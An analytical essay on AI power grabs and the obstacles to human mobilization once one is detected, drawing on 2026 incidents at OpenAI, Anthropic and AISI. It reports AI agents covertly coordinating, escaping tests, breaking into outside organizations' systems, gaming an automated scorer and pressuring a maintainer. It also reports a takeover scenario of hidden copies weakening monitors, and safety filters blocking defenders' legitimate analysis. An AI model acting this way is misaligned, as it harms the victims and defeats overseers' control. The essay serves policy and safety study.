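# Why human defenders might fail to mobilize against a detected AI power grab

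## From detecting an AI power grab to stopping it

An AI power grab is an attempt by an AI system to gain control of resources, institutions or force that humans did not mean to give it and could not easily take back. Most research on the subject is about whether a system would attempt one, and how developers could train a system that would not. A smaller and newer literature covers what happens after somebody detects an attempt. Humans appear to have a large advantage at that point because they own the data centers, power stations and armies, but their actual odds depend on how much of these resources they would commit, and how soon.

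The definition covers events that would look very different from each other. In a sudden grab, a model running inside a company might copy itself overnight onto rented and stolen computers in several countries, then break into the networks its operators would need in order to stop it. An institutional grab would cause no visible disruption. A ministry might let AI agents draft its budgets, screen its job applicants and manage its computer security, and over two years the agents might steer money and access towards arrangements that no minister could undo without the ministry ceasing to function. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, described a case between the two, in which AI systems recruit human allies who rent servers and buy property for them. Because people would own the property on paper, the authorities would struggle to tell what it was for. Karnofsky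 thought that even after outsiders could see that the systems were seeking autonomy, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous". The Institute for Security and Technology, in a *Q&A* (2026), also expects humans to lose control gradually at first, without a single alarming event.

Much of the policy literature uses a wider term, loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That can happen by accident, for instance when many automated systems interact faster than people can follow. A power grab is what Gruetzemacher calls an adversarial case, where the system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends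 circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate in deliberate, authorized stages and depends far more on human decisions.

### Five steps

Defenders need five things to stop an AI power grab. The first is detection, which means that at least one person or body able to raise the alarm has good evidence of the attempt. The second is attribution, which means establishing which system acted, who runs it, and whether it was following instructions, malfunctioning or pursuing its own aim. Third, enough of the people with power to act must agree that they face a threat. Fourth, they must decide together what to do, and fifth, somebody must carry out the decision while it can still work.

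Suppose a model at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, begins sending its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to an outside cloud account. If the model has edited the logs, the engineer on duty sees nothing and no one responds. If the logs are intact, the trail may lead to a shell company, and a foreign intelligence service would have left similar traces. Even if investigators conclude that the model was responsible, executives may decide that its behavior was a quirk of a test. If they take it seriously, they may still wait for competitors and the government to act too, either because they hope others will bear the burden (free riding) or because they would act only if sure that enough others would (an assurance problem). By the time everyone agrees to shut the system down, copies may have been running in other countries for days.

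Defenders must succeed at each of the five steps to reach the next. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, independent of the others, defenders would complete all five about 59 percent of the time. This figure only illustrates how modest risks add up, because the steps are not independent in practice. Firm attribution makes agreement easier, and a well-rehearsed plan makes a decision quicker.

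Incident-response specialists usually work with a shorter list. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, following the standard American scheme for cyberattacks. An organization with one chief can move from verification to response with a phone call, but rival companies and states must negotiate politically, which is why agreement and joint decision need to be separate steps.

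### The case for expecting a quick response

The optimistic claim rests first on resources, since people today own nearly everything an AI system would need to hold power, including chips, electricity, factories, land, and money in banks that can freeze an account. Second, people mostly share an interest in resisting. Civil wars divide a population because different groups stand to gain from different outcomes, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, apart from the few who would welcome one. Third, populations can mobilize quickly. Karnofsky compares the AI systems to rebels, who mostly avoid isolated and doomed attacks until they see an opening to win together, and the comparison fits human defenders at least as well. People who have tolerated a danger for years may start fighting it within days once they see it clearly and see others acting.

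AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made a version of the argument in 2020, which Joe Carlsmith (2022) quotes at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Garfinkel reasoned that if progress is gradual, people should notice signs of trouble well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not continue with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. A blunter popular form is President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them", reported by Scribner (2026) in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

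Some writers who worry about AI takeover accept that people might be able to stop it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks human correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe. He can imagine a bad incident leading to product recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans that would previously have seemed out of the question. He notes that societies have already held back from some technologies. Nuclear accidents helped to shrink nuclear power in the United States, and nobody clones people. Karnofsky grants that if it became obvious to everyone that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas that house most of the servers. Much of the disagreement is about whether and when this would become obvious to everyone.

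### Would people heed a warning?

Governments' response to earlier alarms is one reason to doubt that detecting an AI power grab would lead them to stop it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for an AI warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a response. Soares looks at gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argues that restricting it should have been easy, because it had few enthusiasts and little money behind it, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people. Yet campaigners got nowhere near a global ban. AI, by contrast, has huge commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is murkier. Soares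 concludes that anyone who still expects governments to act sensibly after an AI warning shot needs to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

One commenter under the post disputed the inference, citing times when governments did act forcefully, namely the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, the program that secured Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and the tracking of asteroids. Another replied in Soares's defense that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

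COVID-19 is a single case, and Soares's evidence concerns reform after the event. During the emergency, governments closed borders and schools within weeks, at enormous economic cost. A power grab in progress would look more like March 2020 than like the years that followed, at least if people recognized it, so a government that fails to prepare after a warning might still fight an attack. The pandemic is stronger evidence that earlier shocks would not leave defenders prepared than that defenders would fail to respond to an attack.

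Preparation may be the factor that people can change. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect any warning to be unclear and the response to be poor. But they also recall that after September 11 the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because officials who already wanted to do so had found an excuse. On this view, a shock changes policy when people with a plan are already in place. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions for a useful warning, including that a response is available, that people blame AI for the event, and that the event turns them against further AI development. A cyberattack could easily fail to meet the last condition, because the natural reaction is to buy more AI for defense.

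In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why people might not switch the system off. The first is that the most powerful models run in corporate data centers, and companies are slow to shut down a source of revenue. They write that when developers observed models planning to steal their own weights, the developers found a reason to dismiss each case, either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. The incidents of 2026 offer better evidence on this than anything available when they wrote. Their second reason is that a system smarter than people would hide its intentions until its code was already running somewhere out of reach, perhaps in a rogue state's data center.

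If an AI can hide its power grab completely, the response fails at detection and the later steps don't matter. But this argument assumes an AI far more capable than its opponents. Carlsmith warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable", and notes that the outcome of an attempt depends on the opposition as well as the attacker, including defenders who have AI tools of their own. Many systems fall between today's models and a superintelligence, and somebody might well catch one of them attempting a power grab.

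Even there, Carlsmith does not think warnings would suffice. Developers may train away the behavior they saw without changing the aim behind it. For example, a model punished for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems would also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts would fail, and developers could mistake the lack of warnings for progress. Some developers would continue despite knowing the risk, for profit or because they judge it smaller than others do.

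### Latent power and mobilized power

It helps to divide human power into latent power, which is everything the defenders could use, and mobilized power, which is what they actually commit. Both camps tend to treat the two as one quantity. Mobilization means committing enough resources, together and in time, to stop the attempt.

Economists who study wars, lobbying and patent races have a simple tool for this, the contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' committed efforts into a probability that each wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions* (2012), review the main versions. The most common one, which Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying in 1980, puts the AI's chance of winning at

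P = A^m / (A^m + H^m), where H = uR.

Here A is the AI's effort, H is the defenders' effort, R is the defenders' latent power, and u is the share of that power they mobilize, from 0 to 1. The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage in effort affects the chance of winning. Jia and colleagues treat a low m as noise. When m is near zero, each side has a roughly even chance, and as m grows without limit, the side with more effort becomes certain to win. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding".

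If A is 1 and R is 20, humans hold twenty times the AI's resources. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

| Share mobilized (u) | Defenders' effort (H) | AI's chance, m = 1 | AI's chance, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 17% | 3.8% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 83% | 96% |

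If everyone mobilizes, the AI has about one chance in twenty of winning at m = 1 and one in four hundred at m = 2. At 5 percent mobilization, the odds are even for both values of m. The sides are evenly matched whenever uR = A, so the break-even share is A/R whatever the exponent. A higher m makes the result more lopsided on either side of that point, which improves the defenders' chances if mobilization is above A/R and worsens them if it is below.

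The early contributions also matter most. At m = 1, going from 5 to 10 percent mobilization lowers the AI's chance of success by 17 percentage points, while going from half to full mobilization lowers it by little more than 4. This supports the optimists, because a defense can work even if many people don't take part, but it fails if nearly everyone waits.

Jia and colleagues describe a variant that weights each side by how well it uses its effort. If the AI got four times as much out of each unit of effort, its chance against full mobilization at m = 1 would rise from about 5 to 17 percent, and the break-even share would rise from 5 to 20 percent. Another of their variants allows a draw, which is relevant because Carlsmith considers outcomes in which people can neither remove a system nor accept the losses from trying, and end up sharing power with it.

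First, a single number for power leaves out timing. Suppose the AI's resources, A, double every month while the defenders argue, and let m = 1 here and below. Mobilizing 40 percent in the first month would have held the AI to an 11 percent chance of success. Three months later, A has reached 8, and mobilizing the same 40 percent leaves the AI with a 50 percent chance.

The formula also leaves out which defenders act. The operator of the data center where the system runs may count for more than an army on another continent, and no number of willing bystanders can replace the one official who can sign the order. The fight can also take place at several sites at once. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) deals with Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide their resources among several battlefields. Suppose the AI needs to keep only one of ten data centers. If the defenders mobilize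 all 20 of their units and spread them evenly, two to each site, while the AI puts its single unit into one site, the AI has a one in three chance of keeping that site. Applying the formula to the total effort instead gives it a one in twenty-one chance.

Finally, the formula takes u as given, and most of the dispute is about u.

### No agreed trigger

Before defenders can mobilize, someone has to declare an emergency. RAND's July 2025 study of government and company readiness, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks differed on escalation, and experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs would be. Detection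 rested largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study also warned that containment might not work if a system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed, so time spent arguing over whether an incident qualifies as an emergency could make it harder to contain.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a simulated crisis run with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, fifteen to twenty of them played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional state-backed model for large-scale cyberattacks. Because they lacked clear triggers for action, the participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The attackers were human, so the exercises are indirect evidence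 about an AI power grab, but an AI system with its own aims would hardly be easier to classify.

Some laws now set thresholds for reporting AI incidents, but most apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found that in most cases both require actual harm before a developer must report. Under SB 53, a model's weights leaving the company count as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage results. This is nearly the opposite of what a power grab requires, because defenders need to act when the weights are copied, and the harm may come months later, where the developer cannot see it. SB 53 requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. Public health offers a better precedent, since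 World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues built a framework on that principle, with immediate escalation if weights escape or the developer loses control. But when they tested it on ten incidents, it classified a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent as an "alert", which calls for information sharing or support rather than full escalation.

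Low thresholds are also risky. The libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that a governor who can declare an AI emergency on vague grounds may suspend laws and commandeer property when there is no emergency. It wants objective, verifiable triggers, and would require independent scrutiny of a company's internal warning before acting on it. A fast-moving power grab might not leave time for that scrutiny. Cato and the RAND team have different fears, but both want the rules settled before an emergency.

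In the United States, most of those rules are still proposals. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* described several bills before Congress in the autumn of 2026. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

Even after a clear trigger and a prompt decision, someone would still have to carry out the shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen if American authorities concluded tomorrow that they had to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. They considered the most favorable case, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify, and found that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and legally. If the companies involved did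 not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the system either, since data centers that lost theirs in two recent events kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues observe that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

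## How people responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Colgan and colleagues worked with a hypothetical escape, but a real one took place in July 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test and were not seeking lasting control, so the incident was much smaller than an AI power grab. People still had to notice it, work out who was responsible and decide what to do. Several of the organizations involved have published what they did and when.

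### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Some agents also reached the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed examples of both in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and let the tests resume.

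By July 8 the agents were in contact again. The fullest account of the following days is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack, which began on July 10. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

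The attacking AI agents mobilized quickly. After one agent showed a way in and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack, over 90 percent soon took part, though a few refused on ethical grounds. Human defenders could hardly match that speed and participation, but the comparison is a little unfair. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single research model, and many were stuck on tests they could not solve, so they had little to disagree about.

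Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort through security alerts. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 16 it told the public that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it could not identify the model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that when staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A defender with less expertise might have lost days after the commercial models blocked its requests.

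For four days after that disclosure, OpenAI did not know that the agents behind the publicly reported attack were its own. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a security alert led OpenAI's staff to them. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it on July 21. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said a week later that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

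Human action was only part of the reason the attack on Hugging Face died down. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The agents had also found little that helped with their test. Attackers who wanted to hold on to Hugging Face's servers would have strained its defenses much more.

The earlier interval, the almost eight weeks between the first observations in late May and the alert on July 19, is the most worrying. Whether those observations amounted to detection is debatable, since one agent leaving notes and reaching a forbidden website could look like a glitch. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". No rival or hostile government prevented one, and OpenAI would have lost little by stopping the runs in May. But the information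 never reached anyone who both understood it and had the authority to act.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. Claude's prompt said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor had left it with access. Anthropic notified the contractor and began contacting the three organizations on July 27, and published its findings on July 30.

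The earliest of these intrusions took place in April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Hugging Face did spot the attack on it, but it is an AI company with AI defenses, so its success is little evidence of what an ordinary business would have noticed. The three Claude models also behaved differently from one another. The oldest kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped once it recognized that the target was real.

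The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. On July 28 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. Within an hour of the alert, its staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressed its volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

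AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not escape. The activity started on July 25, but general security monitoring did not detect it until three days later. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

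### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, right after discovering it, suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. This response contradicted Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that developers would find a reason to dismiss each alarming incident. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

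Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It also paused because an unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the attack, appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. The policy had committed the company to pausing at that point. This is modest evidence that thresholds agreed in calm times can work, since the policy helped bring about an expensive decision. But OpenAI had written the rule, judged for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold, and was already rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

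One of the new measures addresses the missing trigger described earlier. When OpenAI's monitoring raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the approach of May and June, when uncertainty had counted in favor of carrying on. OpenAI put the monitoring's overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the models it watches, which is a lot for a company to devote to a danger that had so far done limited damage.

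Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. It told Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. Axios noted that neither company was stopping, and that the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic went further in October, suspending live internet access in its evaluations after more cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions on outside websites.

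OpenAI's new arrangements were tested on September 20, when a research model in training got limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, the alert that exposed the agents had come eleven days after they regained internet access. After the September breach, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

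| Incident | Activity began | Operator noticed | Operator told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 10 | July 19 | July 21 |
| Claude enters three organizations' systems | April (earliest case) | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Agents misbehave in AISI's tests | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Late September |

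In each case the operator owned or controlled the machines the agents ran on, and could stop the agents soon after deciding to. Most of the delay was in noticing the incident. Money and engineering can improve detection, and OpenAI got much better at it in two months.

OpenAI has also claimed that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack early. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the monitoring system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That result deserves some caution because the company had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring of exactly this behavior. The September breach is better evidence, since nobody knew in advance what to look for.

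Preventing escapes has proved harder than noticing them. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the September pause became public just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Days later, the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for balancing persistence against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

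OpenAI resumed training in October without internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had used its own agents to look for gaps in the few connections it had left open after July, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. METR and Redwood found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that month. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* notes that by then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

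In November OpenAI described a longer list of requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In September it had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in guidelines that covered only reinforcement learning, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The most concrete addition is a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the November post. OpenAI built this control into the systems that run its models, so the control could not stop a copy running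 on somebody else's computers.

### The outside investigation

On July 24, three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on July 29.

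The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to examine more data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. The company also gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. Wijk and colleagues praised this cooperation as an excellent precedent.

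The investigation also had considerable limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the other. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated itself, or how training had produced the behavior. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network that ended on July 19. They could not question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI to read the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators said it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

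The excluded subjects matter most for the problem of mobilization. Outsiders deciding whether to trust a developer after an incident would want to know why its staff missed the early signs and whether its fixes would hold. The public has mainly the company's own account of both. Weeks before the report came out, METR called for independent root-cause investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder. Cotra went further in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, arguing that the field needs agreed rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

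### A warning shot, and how loud

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, considers the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, developers had publicly reported cheating such as a single agent tampering with the tests meant to check its work. She estimates that the July agents had gone more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover.

In her scenario, agents would first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They would then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same models by then, the group could seize hard power. She fears there may not be another warning as clear as this one, because later agents could be better at hiding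 their actions and companies could play down what they find.

Her "more than half" is an impression of how far the agents' behavior had changed, and no one has a scale to check it against. It depends heavily on what surprised the investigators: the number of agents, their willingness to help one another and the ambition of their joint projects. It is less informative about the later stages, when agents would have to keep control of computers whose owners were actively trying to remove them.

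More sceptical readers point to the test conditions. OpenAI had left out many of the protections its public products have, and later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the usual ChatGPT setup. Impossible tasks also played a part. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed on their message board. An agent with a solvable problem and ordinary safeguards might have behaved quite well.

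Anthropic interpreted its own incidents even more mildly. It said they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. It expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and containment, along with more alignment work, could overcome the risk. This is closer to the response that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, although Anthropic also stopped its tests, told the victims and asked METR for an outside review. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

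AISI's findings don't fully support either view. In some runs its agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tests can't be the whole explanation. But AISI could not say how far the agents knew they were dealing with real people. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at level 2 on a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, where the means of control have fundamentally broken down. It complained that commentary had been either very alarmist or too dismissive.

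OpenAI's September breach strengthens part of Cotra's case, that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle" because the agents keep improving. The company had spent two months and a great deal of money on containment, and a model still found a way out. But a person was looking at the breach within 18 minutes. If detection can keep pace with the models' abilities, the July attack won't have been the last clear warning.

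None of these incidents shows how people would respond to an AI system that was trying to defeat them. In the July transcripts, the agents' reasoning about deception concerned the test's automated scorer, and the investigators found no case where it was aimed at people. The agents also ran on their operators' machines, and switching them off would not have hurt any business or ministry. In a real power grab, the AI would try to deceive people and would be harder to switch off. A power grab would also frighten people more, so their limited reaction to a break-in that caused limited damage does not prove that they would react weakly to an attempt to seize power. The signals missed in May may be more relevant, because the first traces of a real power grab could look just as minor.

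### Officials, legislators and courts

The official response in the United States began with requests for information. By August 6, according to IST, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had instructed the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups had written to the White House and Congress asking for a federal investigation. These steps make it easier to hold a company accountable later, but none would have stopped an agent.

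The White House arranged for AI executives to meet President Trump on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the attack. By then OpenAI had completed one pause and was in the middle of another. A Senate hearing followed on September 30, and the dispute also led to lawsuits. A developer could finish a round of changes before officials had heard its account in public. If the agents had been spreading to other companies' computers during those ten weeks, the number of machines to shut down would have grown while officials deliberated.

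Nearly all the concrete changes of 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and it set its own standards for monitoring and safety reviews. Anthropic decided for itself to suspend internet access, and METR and Redwood investigated under an agreement that OpenAI could have declined. As of December, the AI Kill Switch Act and the other proposals before Congress had still not become law.

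Legislators had passed the binding rules most relevant to such incidents, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, before the July attack. In most cases, neither law requires a developer to report an incident until it has caused harm. SB 53 makes an exception when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, but the attack may not have met it, because the agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer and paid little attention to the people who ran the test.

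## Not knowing who or what is behind an attack

Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but nobody knew whose agent it was until OpenAI recognized its own models on July 20. Attribution involves four questions: which machines the attack came from, which model was acting, whose model it was, and whether the model was following instructions, malfunctioning or pursuing an aim of its own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal for legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, divides responsibility for AI cyberattacks similarly and notes that settling one part does not settle the rest. For instance, Hugging Face analyzed the attack with a Chinese model, and someone who found that model running on its servers could not have told from the model who was operating it.

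### Machines, models, owners and aims

Investigators usually start with the machines an attack came from, but an AI can work through machines that belong to other people. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four outside services, and had relayed traffic through one of those accounts. A victim who traced the attack to that account would have been led to its owner, who was also a victim.

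An AI model behind an attack is harder to identify than a human hacking group. Analysts recognize human groups by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they do things. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that these habits could converge as attackers hand the work to AI agents. Google's security researchers saw something like this in the autumn of 2026, when criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups were both experimenting with publicly available AI attack tools. They also found a server that wrote and launched attacks without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server was connected to several commercial and locally run models, so more than one model may have been behind its attacks. However, Google noted that these AI tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make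 them easier to catch. The server's operator also left comments in Russian, though these could have been written to mislead investigators.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the victim of an attack by an AI agent can see what the agent does but has no direct way to connect it to the person or company running it. Billing records may not help, because thieves break into companies' cloud accounts and resell their AI access. In some of the cases Google described, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. An agent that has escaped by itself may be easier to trace at first, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). It has no associates to investigate, but investigators can trace it to the company that built and trained it. This becomes harder as the agent acquires computers of its own.

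The purpose of an attack is hardest to establish because the same actions fit several explanations. An agent that collects passwords and opens a route to the internet might be working for a thief, cheating on a test or preparing to escape its operator. In a test of hacking ability, scanning a network for openings looks like the assigned work. When a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the test network during such an evaluation on June 27, the company judged that it did not need to stop the evaluation, according to OhmyNews' Korean report *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*.

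According to The Decoder, METR says a proper inquiry into an AI's behavior would need investigators who can run the models themselves and reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Neither the victim of an attack nor a foreign government has any of this access.

Even people with good access can disagree about what an attacker wanted. OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how the automated scorer worked. The possible explanations also overlap. No human told the agents to attack, but other agents sent them assignments, which they may have taken for instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain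 cases. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta could be right about the company, and the agents could still have had an aim that nobody gave them.

The response that would work depends on the purpose behind the attack. If a criminal gave the orders, the police can arrest the criminal, and other copies of the model are no more dangerous than before. If the model malfunctioned, its developer can fix the fault and restart the model. If the model is pursuing an aim of its own, there may be nobody to arrest or deter, and every copy is suspect, including those used by hospitals, ministries and the investigators.

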